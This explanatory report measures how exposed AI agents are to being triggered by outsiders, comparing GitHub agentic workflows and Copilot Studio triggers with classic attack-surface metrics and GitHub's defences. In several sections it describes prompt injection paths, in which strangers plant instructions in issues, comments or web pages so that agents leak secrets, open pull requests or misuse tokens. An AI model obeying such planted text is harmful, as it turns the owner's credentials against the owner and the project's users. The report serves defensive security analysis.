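# Measuring Who Can Trigger an AI Agent as Part of Its Risk

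## What it means for an outsider to trigger an agent

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can take actions as well as produce text. The tools might let it read files, run commands, search the web, send email or edit code. The term has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, loosely defines an agent in its issue brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) as a system that uses external tools to pursue a goal for a user.

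Some agents run only when a person asks, while others start automatically when a certain event occurs. The owner chooses this event, called the trigger, when setting up the agent. It could be a new email, a submitted form or a set time of day, and each occurrence starts a run with nobody present. A stranger who can cause the event can make the agent run. If the stranger can also write the text that comes with the event, the agent will run on that text with its owner's permissions. Trigger exposure here means who can cause an agent to run, and with what input.

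### How an event starts an agent

Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* describes how an event can start an agent in Copilot Studio, the company's tool for building custom agents, without a user typing anything. A connected service first registers an event, such as a new file in OneDrive or a completed task in Planner. The trigger then sends the agent a payload, a message containing details of the event and any instructions the agent's author attached. The agent chooses among actions that the author defined in advance and carries them out.

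The agent needs somebody's authority to do this. According to the same page, triggers run on the credentials of the agent's author, and Microsoft warns that people who use a published agent might reach data or cause actions under those credentials. A later Microsoft notice, reposted by itelio, announced a second option, in public preview from 30 July 2026, in which triggers run on the end user's credentials. Neither option limits the agent to the authority of a stranger whose email triggers it.

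### GitHub and its vocabulary

Much of the published research on outside triggers concerns GitHub, the website where many software projects keep their code. A repository holds a project's files and their change history, and anyone can view a public one. GitHub's glossary defines a collaborator as a person with read and write access whom the owner has invited. An issue is a post on a repository that suggests an improvement, describes a task or asks a question, and anyone can create one on a public repository. Labels are tags that sort issues, for example into bug reports and feature requests. People without write access can still propose changes to the code by making a fork, which is a personal copy on their own account, editing it, and opening a pull request to ask the project to take in the edits.

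An outsider is someone without write access to the repository, workspace or account that the agent serves. This can include someone whose code is already in the project. GitHub's glossary, for example, uses "contributor" for a person who has had a pull request merged but lacks collaborator access.

Continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD) is automation that builds, tests and releases software when a repository changes. GitHub's service for this is GitHub Actions. GitHub explains that a project stores a workflow file in its repository, which lists one or more jobs and the events that start them. A job is a series of steps, and each step runs either a script or an "action", which is code that someone has packaged for others to reuse. Jobs run on a machine called a runner, which is either a fresh virtual machine that GitHub supplies for each run or a server that the owner provides.

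An ordinary workflow runs the same commands every time. *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "agentic workflow" for a workflow that calls a language-model agent as it runs. GitHub released a product for this, GitHub Agentic Workflows, as a technical preview on 13 February 2026 and moved it to public preview on 11 June (GitHub, 2026). The owner writes instructions in plain language, and the software turns them into a standard Actions workflow. Runs can start from issue and pull request events, on a schedule, by hand, or through a command in a comment.

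A running agent may have access to whatever the runner has. At the start of every job, GitHub creates a credential called the GITHUB_TOKEN, which is restricted to the repository that contains the workflow. It expires when the job finishes, after six hours at most on GitHub's own machines. Other secrets can give wider access and last longer. In June 2026, Microsoft's threat intelligence team listed cloud credentials, package publishing tokens and keys for third-party services among the things a runner may receive. Someone who steals a publishing token may be able to release software under the project's name, which could harm the project's users too. The harm an agent could do if someone hijacked it, given its tools, permissions and secrets, is usually called its blast radius.

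### An agent that labels new issues

Busy projects receive more issues than their maintainers can sort, and GitHub lists issue triage and labelling first among the tasks for agentic workflows. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses as its main example a real issue labeller from openai/codex, the public repository of OpenAI's coding agent. In the paper's simplified version, opening an issue starts a job that copies the issue's title and body into a prompt, below a request to choose suitable labels. The agent returns a list of labels, and a second job passes it to a script that applies them to the issue.

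Anyone who can open an issue can start the agent, because this workflow allows every user to invoke the action that runs it. The setting that controls who may invoke the action is a guard, meaning a check outside the model that stops unauthorised people from reaching the agent. The maintainers had an obvious reason to leave it open, since a labeller that skipped issues from outsiders would be of little use on a public repository.

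The outsider supplies the title and the body, both of which are free text. The workflow places them next to the maintainers' instructions, and the model receives everything as one prompt.

Two labellers with the same trigger can differ greatly in what they can do. If the agent can only return a list of labels, the worst outcome may be a mislabelled issue. Microsoft's *Safe Agentic Automation* describes a similarly limited agent that starts on every new issue, has read-only permissions, and has adding a comment as its only declared write action. GitHub's product takes the same approach by default. It gives the agent read-only tokens, keeps secrets in separate jobs, and allows only the write actions that the owner declared. By contrast, Microsoft's threat intelligence team found a fork of a major documentation project where every new issue started an agent that could search the repository,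 read its files and open pull requests.

In the openai/codex case, the agent's output goes into a script. Wang and colleagues treat this as a route to harm even if the agent has no dangerous tools, because an outsider who influences the agent's answer also influences any later step that relies on it. The output is also public, so an outsider can read the labels, or a comment the agent posts, and learn what effect their text had. An agent that can both read a secret and post a public comment could leak the secret in that comment.

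These questions closely follow four properties that Wang and colleagues use to describe reusable actions: what the agent can do, whether a workflow can put outside text into its prompt, who may invoke it, and where its output goes. In their account, the risk comes from how a workflow combines these properties, none of which is a vulnerability by itself. They say that an outsider who can both supply the text and start the run has a direct path to the agent.

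### Starting the run and writing the input

Opening an issue both starts the labeller's run and fills in its prompt. Starting a run and filling in its prompt are separate powers, even though one act exercises both here.

Fendley and colleagues supply the standard terms. Their attacker can open issues, submit pull requests and forms, send emails, or update records in a connected service, as any member of the public can, but is not a maintainer, collaborator or organisation member. Triggering is direct when the outsider's action starts the run, and indirect when an authorised person starts the run and the agent then reads content that an outsider wrote. A maintainer who reads a stranger's bug report and asks the agent to fix the bug has triggered it indirectly on the stranger's behalf, probably without realising it. The paper's definition of direct triggering also says that the outsider's action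 supplies the content. That fits the labeller, but an outsider may be able to start a run without supplying its content, or the reverse.

An outsider may be able to start an agent without being able to give it any input, as when the agent runs on every new issue but reads only a file that the maintainers wrote. Someone who wants to cause trouble can still exploit this, because runs cost money. Microsoft counts each trigger payload in Copilot Studio towards the owner's bill and notes that triggers firing too often can push an agent over its quota, after which the service may slow it down. GitHub charges for machine time and model use. By default, it caps model use at 1,000 credits (about $10) per run, but this cap does not limit how many runs a stranger can start.

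The opposite case is probably more common. GitHub's documentation for Agentic Workflows includes a sample workflow that runs once a day, reviews recent issues, pull requests and discussions, and writes a status report. No outsider can start it, but on a public repository outsiders may have written much of what it reads. A timer fits the definition of indirect triggering only loosely, since no authorised person starts each run, but the outsider is in much the same position of writing something and waiting for the agent to read it.

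A research assistant that reads public web pages and that only its owner can start has a narrower trigger than the labeller. But anyone who can publish or comment on a page the assistant might open can write text that it reads. Its answer goes to the owner's screen, where the author of a hostile page normally cannot see it. Its tools may well be more powerful than the labeller's, because owners tend to give a personal assistant access to their files, mail and logged-in accounts, so its blast radius is possibly much larger. Calling the assistant "private" because only its owner can start it would miss most of the risk.

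### Prompt injection, and why the trigger matters

An outsider hopes to use prompt injection on either agent, which means placing text in the agent's input so that the agent treats it as instructions. The Frontier Model Forum traces the problem to the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. A prompt containing a request for labels and a quoted issue includes both, and the model has to determine which sentences are instructions. Before they began their own tests, Microsoft's researchers had observed injection attempts in public repositories against AI-assisted workflows from several vendors.

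Security writers also divide prompt injection into direct and indirect, but they are describing how the hostile text arrives, whereas direct and indirect triggering describe who starts the run. In the Forum's usage, an injection is direct if a user types the hostile text into the system, and indirect if the system retrieves it from a web page, document or tool result. If an email agent runs on each new message, a hostile email therefore combines direct triggering with indirect injection, because the sender starts the run and the text arrives as material for the agent to process.

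Changing only the trigger shows what it contributes. Suppose the labeller keeps its model, prompt and tools, but runs only when a collaborator asks for labels on a particular issue. The outsider's text still reaches the model, but the outsider no longer chooses when, and the collaborator has at least had the chance to look at the issue first. This protection is weaker than it sounds because, as Fendley and colleagues point out, the authorised person may not notice everything the agent will read, and an outsider may be able to change the content after the person has checked it.

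The number of attempts changes as well, and this may matter most. Suppose an injection works one time in a hundred and each attempt is independent, which is not quite true of real attempts. If an outsider can start the agent by opening an issue, and opens 100 issues, the chance that at least one injection succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If a collaborator must start the agent and does so on only one of those issues, the chance is 1%, even though the model is equally resistant in both cases.

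Results on tests of that resistance have improved a good deal. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 scenarios the company tried in a browser, the setting closest to the research assistant. On a general benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, calls that model the company's most robust to date on an external benchmark of indirect injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives success rates for GPT-5.6 Sol of about 0.05% for direct injections and 3.77% for indirect ones, and cautions that these percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a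 real breach.

That caution applies to all such figures, partly because of who can trigger the agent. An owner can learn little from a success rate after 15 attempts if strangers can start the agent 500 times. The rate also doesn't measure what happens after an attack succeeds. The Forum observes that the same injection might do little in a tightly sandboxed agent with few permissions, but might expose data or change systems if the agent has broad access to files and stored credentials. It also notes that agents facing public channels receive more untrusted input.

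Trigger exposure is therefore a risk factor alongside blast radius and the model's resistance to injection, and different people control them. A model developer can raise resistance without any action from repository owners. An owner can reduce the blast radius by removing a token from a workflow, or reduce trigger exposure by restricting who may start it, but neither change affects the model's resistance.

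## How software attack surfaces have been measured

Security researchers were measuring who can reach a program long before programs contained language models. Their usual term is the attack surface, which means the parts of a system that an attacker can use to enter it, send it data or take data out. *Attack Surface Definitions* (Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea to a 2003 magazine article by Michael Howard of Microsoft. Also in 2003, Howard and two other researchers devised a way to quantify it.

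### Counting opportunities for attack

Howard, Pincus and Wing wanted to know whether a new release of a system was more secure than the one before it. In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, they count attack opportunities, which are features more likely than others to be used in an attack, such as an open network socket or an enabled guest account. They chose this over counting known bugs, which misses undiscovered bugs and treats those that are hard to exploit like those that are easy, and over counting security bulletins, which ignores how a particular machine is set up. The result is always relative, so it can show that one version is more exposed than another on a fixed list of features, but not that either is secure.

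They describe the surface along three dimensions. "Targets and enablers" are the processes and data that an attacker wants to control, plus whatever else the attacker uses on the way. "Channels and protocols" are the means of communicating with the system and the rules for doing so. "Access rights" specify who may do what to each resource, and the paper writes them as a relation:

Access ⊆ Principals × Resources × Rights

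A principal is a user or a process. The paper adds that a fourth component, a set of conditions, could make a right hold only in certain states of the system. A guard on an agent would be one such condition. For example, a GitHub user may start the labeller only if the user is a collaborator.

The worked example is Howard's Relative Attack Surface Quotient for Windows, which adds up a weight for each instance of a feature. Howard listed 17 features, and Pincus and Wing added three for scripting. Among channels, an open socket adds 1.0 and a named pipe adds 0.8. A service adds 0.4, plus 0.8 if it runs by default and 0.9 if it runs as administrator, so one service can add up to 2.1. An account adds 0.7, plus 0.9 if it has administrator rights and 0.9 if it is the guest account.

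Access rights have no term of their own in this sum, but they affect the weights of other terms. A file adds 0.7 if everyone has full control over it and nothing otherwise. Named pipes get their lower weight because people generally can't reach them over the internet. The paper suggests that it would be better to calculate "local" and "remote" attack surfaces separately, which would give each machine one score for local attackers and another for remote ones.

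Windows NT 4.0 with Microsoft's web server, IIS, scored 598.3 as installed and 395.4 after the researchers applied Microsoft's security checklist. The checklist lowered the score of Windows 2000, which came with IIS switched on, from 342.2 to 305.1. Windows Server 2003 scored lower than Windows 2000 by default, and enabling IIS on it made little difference. These results matched experience, since the Code Red worm had not affected locked-down machines. The match is weak evidence, however, because the researchers drew on the history of attacks on Windows when choosing the features and weights.

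Howard and colleagues also warn against drawing strong conclusions from the total score. A system with many open sockets and no weakly protected files could score the same as one with many weakly protected files and no open sockets, although the two are vulnerable to different attacks. They recommend comparing one class of feature at a time, and they call it a big mistake to compare the scores of Windows and Linux, which face different threats.

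### Dividing damage by effort

Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing of Carnegie Mellon University then developed a metric that did not depend on a list of past attacks. *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007) gives the fullest account of the method, which has three steps.

The first step is to find the resources an attacker could use, which come in three kinds.

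- **Methods** are the program's functions. A method that receives data from outside is an entry point, and one that sends data out is an exit point. An entry point is direct if a user or another system calls it, or if it reads stored data itself. It is indirect if another method passes the data on to it.
- **Channels** are connections such as sockets.
- **Untrusted data items** are things like files and database records that persist between runs. An attacker can write to one and wait for the program to read it.

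GitHub's sample agent that writes a daily status report takes in outsiders' issues in the same way.

The second step gives each resource a weight, the damage potential-effort ratio:

der = damage potential ÷ effort

A method's damage potential depends on the privilege with which it runs, because an attacker who takes over the method gains that privilege. A channel's damage potential depends on its protocol, and a data item's on its type. For all three, effort is the work of acquiring the access rights needed to use the resource. The metric divides damage potential by effort, so each resource's score depends on who can reach it. A method that anyone can call keeps its full damage value, while one that only an administrator can call is divided by a larger number. CVSS, the common scoring system for individual vulnerabilities, also counts the access an attacker needs.

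Effort here does not include the skill and time needed to write a working exploit because, by design, the measurement does not depend on assumptions about the attacker's abilities.

The third step adds up the ratios within each kind of resource. If M is the set of entry and exit points, C the channels and I the untrusted data items, the measurement is a triple of sums:

⟨ Σ der(m) for m in M, Σ der(c) for c in C, Σ der(d) for d in I ⟩

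The three sums stay separate, so a large number of files cannot hide a small number of dangerous methods.

### Two FTP servers

In *Measuring the Attack Surfaces of Two FTP Daemons*, Manadhata, Wing and colleagues applied the metric to two file-transfer servers, ProFTPD 1.2.10 and Wu-FTPD 2.6.2, each with a little under 30,000 lines of relevant code. To find entry and exit points, they searched for functions that call standard library routines for input or output. They marked by hand where each program checks a login or changes its own privilege, then generated a call graph, a map of which functions call which. They counted any function that runs before the login check as open to unauthenticated users. They identified channels and files by watching the servers run.

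Next they assigned a number to each level. For privilege, they gave 5 to root, the Unix account that controls the whole machine. They gave 4 to the special account proftpd, which can read every file on the server, and 3 to an ordinary authenticated user. For access rights, they gave 5 to root, 3 to an authenticated user, and 1 to unauthenticated, anonymous and guest users. The table shows the sum for methods, calculated from the counts in the 2007 report.

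| Server | Privilege (value) | Access needed (value) | Entry and exit points | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProFTPD | root (5) | root (5) | 16 | 16.0 |
| ProFTPD | root (5) | authenticated (3) | 25 | 41.7 |
| ProFTPD | root (5) | unauthenticated (1) | 27 | 135.0 |
| ProFTPD | proftpd (4) | authenticated (3) | 10 | 13.3 |
| ProFTPD | proftpd (4) | unauthenticated (1) | 19 | 76.0 |
| ProFTPD | proftpd (4) | anonymous (1) | 10 | 40.0 |
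| Wu-FTPD | root (5) | authenticated (3) | 11 | 18.3 |
| Wu-FTPD | root (5) | unauthenticated (1) | 39 | 195.0 |
| Wu-FTPD | authenticated (3) | authenticated (3) | 14 | 14.0 |
| Wu-FTPD | authenticated (3) | anonymous (1) | 14 | 42.0 |
| Wu-FTPD | authenticated (3) | guest (1) | 41 | 123.0 |

The contributions add up to 322.0 for ProFTPD and 392.3 for Wu-FTPD. Both publications give 312.99 for ProFTPD, which does not match their tables, but ProFTPD has the lower total either way.

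Each server opens one channel that anyone can reach, so both score 1 for channels. The untrusted data items are all files with a damage value of 1, which the researchers divided by 5 for files that only root can use, 4 for the proftpd account, 3 for authenticated users and 1 for everyone. ProFTPD's files total 12/5 + 18/4 + 12/1 = 18.9, and Wu-FTPD's total 23/5 + 12/3 + 9/1 = 17.6. (The first paper printed 21.5 for ProFTPD, which the 2007 report corrected.) ProFTPD is less exposed through its methods but slightly more exposed through its files. The researchers leave the choice to the administrator, who should prefer ProFTPD if worried about attackers gaining privileges and Wu-FTPD if worried about stored files.

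Functions with an access value of 1 account for most of the method score, contributing 251 of ProFTPD's 322 points and 360 of Wu-FTPD's 392. The largest single contribution comes from a group of 39 entry and exit points in Wu-FTPD that run as root before anyone logs in.

The real totals would be higher because the researchers left out indirect entry points. They could not find a tool to trace data from one function to the next. Taint analysis, which later researchers have applied to agentic workflows, does this kind of tracing.

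### How far to trust the numbers

Manadhata and colleagues accept that the values, such as 5 for root and 3 for an ordinary user, are subjective, and they tested how much the choice matters. They fixed the lowest privilege at 3 and the lowest access level at 1, then varied the step between adjacent levels from 1 to 20. With a privilege step of 2 and an access step of 17, ProFTPD scores 349.7 for methods and Wu-FTPD scores 444.6. With steps of 17 and 6, ProFTPD scores 1,785.3 and Wu-FTPD scores 1,672.1, which reverses the ranking. Two administrators who agree on every fact about the servers could therefore disagree about which is more exposed because they chose different step sizes.

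The paper recommends a medium step for privilege and a medium or high step for access, so that both influence the outcome. The published comparison of ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD used a privilege step of 1. At that setting, Wu-FTPD has the higher score for methods whatever the access step, and a plain count of entry and exit points gives the same order (119 for Wu-FTPD and 107 for ProFTPD). Access rights did affect the ranking for files. Wu-FTPD uses slightly more files than ProFTPD but scores lower because more of them require root access. The weights also matter less when one system has far more entry and exit points than the other, as a comparison of two mail servers by the same team showed.

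Even with agreed weights, a larger surface does not necessarily mean more successful attacks. The metric does not assess code quality, and a program with a large surface may contain few vulnerabilities. The claim behind the metric is that those vulnerabilities will probably take less effort to exploit and cause more damage. In support, the FTP paper counted vulnerability reports in three databases and found more for Wu-FTPD than for ProFTPD in each (7 against 3, 4 against 2, and 1 against 0). With two programs and so few reports, this comparison can't separate the effect of exposure from that of code quality, especially since ProFTPD's developers had built it from scratch to be more secure.

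The 2007 report includes two further checks. In a survey of 20 experienced system administrators, 70% agreed that the damage potential-effort ratio indicates how likely attackers are to use a resource. The report also analyses 202 observations from 110 Microsoft security bulletins. Microsoft's severity rating rose with the privilege of the vulnerable method (a coefficient of 0.948) and fell as the access needed to reach it increased (−0.584), and both results were statistically significant. However, Microsoft already considers the difficulty of exploitation when it rates severity, so the analysis shows that the metric's components agree with Microsoft's judgement but does not show that they predict what attackers do. The report leaves a comparison with real attacks to future work.

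The most persuasive evidence for the access term is an anecdote about the Sasser worm, which exploited a flaw in a Windows interface for remote calls. Anyone could reach that interface in Windows 2000 and Windows XP, but Microsoft had restricted it to local administrators in Windows Server 2003 to reduce the attack surface, and the worm did not affect that version. Manadhata and colleagues report that a similar restriction stopped the Zotob worm on newer versions of Windows.

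Reducing the attack surface can also make a system less safe. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu, 2016) gives the example of uninstalling security software. Such software has its own files, channels and privileged code, so removing it lowers the score but also takes away protection. The metric doesn't account for the attacks that a component prevents. It is intended for comparing similar systems and for use alongside other metrics, which partly addresses this problem. A filter that screens incoming issues for an agent would raise the same problem, because the filter also processes outsiders' text.

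Researchers also use "attack surface" to mean different things. Theisen and colleagues reviewed 644 publications that use the phrase and found that 459 (71%) neither define it nor cite a definition. They sorted the definitions that other papers had cited into six themes. In one, the attack surface consists of a program's methods, channels and data. In another, it consists only of the vulnerabilities that users can reach, so a system without vulnerabilities has no attack surface. In a third, it consists of defences such as firewalls. Someone who reports reducing an attack surface may therefore have closed an entry point, fixed a bug or changed a firewall rule. A 2004 definition by Howard, quoted in the review, is the closest to this report's concern with who can trigger an agent from outside. It covers everything that any user can reach and gives the most weight to what people can reach without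 logging in.

Even with an agreed definition, researchers would still have to work out which components belong to the attack surface. In *A Grounded Theory Based Approach to Characterize Software Attack Surfaces*, Moshtari, Okutan and Mirakhorli (2021) examined 1,444 public records of vulnerabilities and weaknesses, noting each attack's entry point, target and method. They identified 254 components that the earlier literature had not included. Earlier work had covered, on average, only 6.7% of the components they found in source code.

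### Counting what attackers use, and how far they get

Nayak, Marino and colleagues (2014), in *Some vulnerabilities are different than others*, propose measuring the exercised attack surface, the portion that attacks have actually used. They observe that attackers never exploit some vulnerabilities, partly because security technologies make them difficult to use. As a sign that usable exploits are scarce, Dumitraș (2014), one of the paper's authors, notes that in 2013 the developer of a criminal hacking kit advertised a $100,000 budget for buying previously unknown ones.

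This measure describes past attacks better than a count of everything reachable does. But Pendleton and colleagues point out that attackers may later turn to parts of the surface they have so far ignored, which makes the measure less useful for new kinds of software. A type of agent that appeared last month will have almost no exercised surface, no matter how many strangers can start it.

Crash records also show which code is reached in actual use, because a program can save a list of the functions that were running when it crashed. *Risk-based attack surface approximation* (Theisen, Herzig et al., 2017) reports that 15.8% of Firefox's files appeared in these records, and that those files contained 73.6% of the browser's known vulnerabilities. The method works well for deciding which code to review first, but it doesn't distinguish crashes caused by strangers from crashes caused by the owner.

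Other metrics measure how deep inside a program a function lies. *Beyond the Attack Surface* (Munaiah and Meneely, 2016) proposed two. Proximity is the average length of the shortest paths through the call graph between a function and the program's entry points, exit points or dangerous functions. Risky walk is the probability that a random path starting at the attack surface will reach the function. Suppose that a function which reads network packets calls a parser half the time, and the parser calls a decompression routine one time in five. A walk from the packet reader reaches the decompression routine with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, if no other route leads there. For a full program, Munaiah and Meneely use PageRank, the algorithm Google developed to estimate how often someone clicking links at random would arrive at each web page.

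They tested both metrics on FFmpeg, which processes video, and Wireshark, which analyses network traffic. Functions and files with a history of vulnerabilities differed significantly from the rest on these metrics, with effects ranging from small to large. They then built a model to predict which code was vulnerable and judged it by the F-measure, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the model's warnings that are correct with the share of vulnerable functions or files it finds. Its average F-measure was 36% higher for FFmpeg and 27% higher for Wireshark than that of a model based on code size and on how heavily parts of the code depend on each other. It was 548% higher than that of models from earlier literature. This last figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the score cannot exceed 1 and the earlier models must therefore have scored about 0.15 or less.

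These results support the idea that distance from an entrance is informative, but they concern where vulnerabilities were found. The random walk simulates an attacker and is not based on data about what attackers did.

### What an agent changes

All these metrics treat a program as a known set of functions with known effects. Newer work allows for the set to change over time. In *Measuring Security in 5G and Future Networks*, Abdelrazek, ElMalki and colleagues (2025) use attack surface exposure as one of three metrics behind a security score for mobile networks. They propose measuring again after operational changes, including the connection of a new phone. But at any moment an analyst can still list the entry points and look up what the code behind each one does.

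Howard and colleagues make this assumption explicit. In their model, every action has a precondition and a postcondition, and a vulnerability is a difference between a system's actual and intended behaviour. An FTP server, for example, should reject an overlong file name. If it runs part of the name as code, a programmer can identify and repair the fault. An agent's intended behaviour, however, may exist only as a paragraph of plain-language instructions. If an agent that is allowed to open pull requests opens one because a stranger told it to in an issue, every function involved has worked as designed. The agent acted for a bad reason, and its owner would struggle to write the missing precondition in a form that software could check.

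The damage side of the ratio also fits agents poorly. Privilege still limits the damage, since an agent can't push code with a read-only token. Within that limit, the model chooses which tools to use and in what order, and the order can matter more than any single tool. The metrics add up the contributions of separate resources, so they give no extra weight to a dangerous combination, such as access to a secret and the ability to post public comments. A random walk on a call graph follows sequences, but it needs fixed probabilities for each step. With an agent, those probabilities depend on the prompt, and the outsider may have written part of the prompt to change them.

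Effort is the easiest term to apply to agents. A labeller that anyone can start would get the lowest effort value, and one that only collaborators can start would get a higher value, just as the login check separates functions in an FTP server. The term doesn't account for repetition, since its value is the same whether an outsider can make one attempt or 500. The value may also be harder to determine for an agent. In the FTP study, the researchers could find the login check by reading one program's source code. For an agent on GitHub, the equivalent check may be in the workflow file, in a packaged action that someone else maintains, or in the platform's settings.

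## How GitHub and agent vendors decide who may start a run

When an outsider opens an issue or a pull request on GitHub, several checks can stop the event before it reaches an agent. GitHub can block workflows for that kind of event or for that person, and for some pull requests it waits until a maintainer approves the run. The workflow file may also restrict whose events can start the agent. The packaged action that runs the agent may then check the person's permissions before it calls the model. An outsider can start the agent directly only if every check is missing or lets them through.

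### Events that any account can cause

GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) calls an event untrusted if someone other than a repository collaborator can trigger it. It announced a limit on what runs started by these events can save to the cache, a store of files that workflows keep to speed up later runs. Before the change, a run that an outsider had influenced could leave a tampered file in the cache. A trusted workflow that the outsider had no power to start, such as a scheduled one, might then load the file and expose its own secrets.

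The table below combines a list of untrusted events from *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*, a study by the cloud security company Wiz, with information from GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target*. "Available" means that the workflow can use the repository's secrets, although the workflow's author decides which steps receive them.

| Event | How an outsider can cause it on a public repository | Secrets |
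|---|---|---|
| pull_request | Open or update a pull request from a fork | Withheld |
| pull_request_target | Open or update a pull request from a fork | Available |
| issues | Open an issue | Available |
| issue_comment | Comment on an issue or pull request | Available |
| discussion, discussion_comment | Start or join a discussion | Available |
| push, schedule, workflow_dispatch (a manual start) | An outsider can't | Available |

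Wiz also lists pull_request_review_comment, a comment on particular lines of a pull request, among the events with access to secrets, but GitHub's documentation groups it with pull_request, where runs from forks get no secrets. GitHub is the better authority on its own platform, and an owner who relied on Wiz's list would just be more cautious than necessary.

Older GitHub documentation says that issue_comment starts a workflow when someone creates, edits or deletes a comment, unless the workflow file limits it to some of these actions. A person can therefore start several runs from one comment by editing it.

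Another event, workflow_run, starts one workflow when a different one is requested or finishes. GitHub (2021) gives the example of a workflow that analyses the results of an earlier run and posts comments on the pull request. The later workflow can access secrets and has a token that can write to the repository, even if the earlier one had neither. GitHub advises workflow authors to treat any files the later workflow receives from the earlier run as untrusted, since they may come from a fork.

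### Pull requests from forks

Pull requests need more care than issues because they can contain code, including changes to the workflow file. Under the `pull_request` trigger, GitHub runs the workflow file from the merge commit, which combines the project with the proposed changes. If the pull request comes from a fork, an outsider controls that file and could rewrite it to print every secret the run receives. GitHub therefore withholds secrets from runs triggered by forks and gives them a read-only token.

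GitHub may also require approval before the run starts. According to RunsOn, which provides runners for GitHub Actions, a maintainer has to approve runs from first-time contributors. GitHub (2021) said approval would help maintainers deal with bad actors, and in its current documentation it describes the purpose as preventing compute abuse, in which strangers use a project's machine time for their own ends. That purpose explains why the check is so narrow. It covers pull requests from forks but not issues or comments, and someone who has had one small fix accepted is no longer a first-time contributor.

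Requiring a maintainer to approve every run would be a much stronger guard. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing prompt injection in live workflows, treats this as a different way to deploy an agent and leaves it out of the defences it evaluates. Withholding approval blocks all the attacks in the paper but leaves the contributor without an automated review, while granting it exposes the workflow to those attacks again.

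GitHub introduced pull_request_target in 2020. It responds to the same actions as pull_request but takes the workflow file from the project's default branch, the main line of its code. Because an outsider can't edit that file, GitHub gives the workflow secrets and a token with write access. This lets the workflow label or comment on pull requests from forks. The event also skips manual approval (The Hacker News, 2026).

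The arrangement is safe if the workflow never runs the fork's code. But some workflow authors want to test a contribution using secrets, for example to download components from a private store, so their workflows fetch the outsider's code and run it with the project's credentials. Security researchers call this a "pwn request", and GitHub says it has been the root cause of multiple supply-chain compromises.

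Running an agent in a `pull_request_target` workflow weakens the argument that the workflow is safe as long as it never executes an outsider's code, because the outsider could still misuse the run through prompt injection.

People who write workflows for agents also have a reason to choose the riskier event, pull_request_target. An agent usually needs a secret key to call its model, and GitHub withholds that key from pull_request runs that come from forks. Isbarov and colleagues tested the vendors' sample workflows mostly as published, but they changed the trigger in Google's from pull_request to pull_request_target so that runs from forks could use secrets. Their results for Google's agent therefore describe a more exposed setup than the one Google published.

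### GitHub's restrictions on pull_request_target

GitHub has tightened the `pull_request_target` event several times since late 2025. The changes announced that November in GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) took effect on 8 December 2025. Until then, GitHub took the workflow file from the branch the pull request targeted. Even after maintainers fixed a vulnerable workflow on the default branch, an outsider could start the faulty version by opening a pull request against an old branch that still contained it. GitHub now always takes the file from the default branch, so a fix there is enough, but outsiders can still start the workflow.

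On 18 June 2026, GitHub (2026) released version 7 of actions/checkout, the standard action for fetching a repository's code. By default, it blocks fetching a fork's pull request code in a pull_request_target run. The restriction doesn't apply to code fetched by other means or to runs started by events such as issue_comment, and workflow authors can switch it off. It also doesn't stop an agent from reading a pull request's title and description.

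The same day, GitHub (2026) previewed workflow execution protections, which let administrators set rules outside the workflow file. Event rules specify which events may start runs, and actor rules specify which people, roles or apps may do so. GitHub evaluates both before a run begins, so a mistake in one workflow file can't override them. By default, anyone with write access can start workflows. *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI* (Smith, 2026) describes how the new rules separate permission to write code from permission to run workflows. GitHub has since made the protections generally available.

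GitHub then changed the default with an event rule that blocks `pull_request_target` in all public repositories from 2 December, except where a policy explicitly allows it (*pull_request_target blocked by default December 2*, 2026). Private repositories keep the old behaviour. GitHub had planned to start on 2 November. It scheduled two-hour trials on 9 and 16 November so that owners could see which workflows would stop.

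This block goes further than the earlier changes because an outsider's pull request no longer starts the workflow. But it applies to only one event. The new default doesn't stop the labeller in openai/codex, which starts when someone opens an issue.

Owners can block other events themselves. Slashdot's *Python Devs Document 'De-fanging Dangerous Triggers In GitHub Actions'* (2026) reports that security developers Seth Larson and Mike Fiedler removed dangerous triggers and applied blocking policies across the GitHub organisations managed by the Python Software Foundation. They warn that issue_comment carries the same risk as pull_request_target. On a paid Team or Enterprise plan, one policy can cover every repository, while owners on the free plan must set it for each repository. A project that wants an agent to respond to strangers' issues can't block the event that triggers it, because that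 would also stop the agent.

Since July 2026, GitHub has also automatically held any run in a public repository that it identifies as a potentially malicious run, until a collaborator with write access approves it through an authenticated web session (GitHub, 2026). The protection targets attackers who use stolen credentials to add harmful workflows, so an ordinary issue that contains a prompt injection may not trigger it.

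### Which agents check the person who starts them

After GitHub starts a workflow, the action that runs the agent may still block the run. Wiz reviewed popular AI actions and found that only Anthropic's Claude Code Action and OpenAI's Codex Action had their own permission check, and both required write access by default. Wiz found no built-in check in Google's Gemini CLI Action, GitHub's ai-inference, Qodo's PR-Agent, CodeRabbit's ai-pr-reviewer or Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review. Because Anthropic's two actions differed, owners could not tell from the vendor alone whether an action had a check.

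Wiz calls the missing checks a design choice, since these actions let workflow authors decide who may start a run. It warns that those authors may not understand the consequences and recommends that every action require write access by default.

The next table sets the check beside some of the default abilities that Wiz recorded for four of the actions.

| Action | Requires write access by default | Can write files | Can run shell commands | Can push code |
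|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Action | Yes | Yes | Git commands only | Yes |
| Codex Action | Yes | In its workspace | In a sandbox | To a limited extent |
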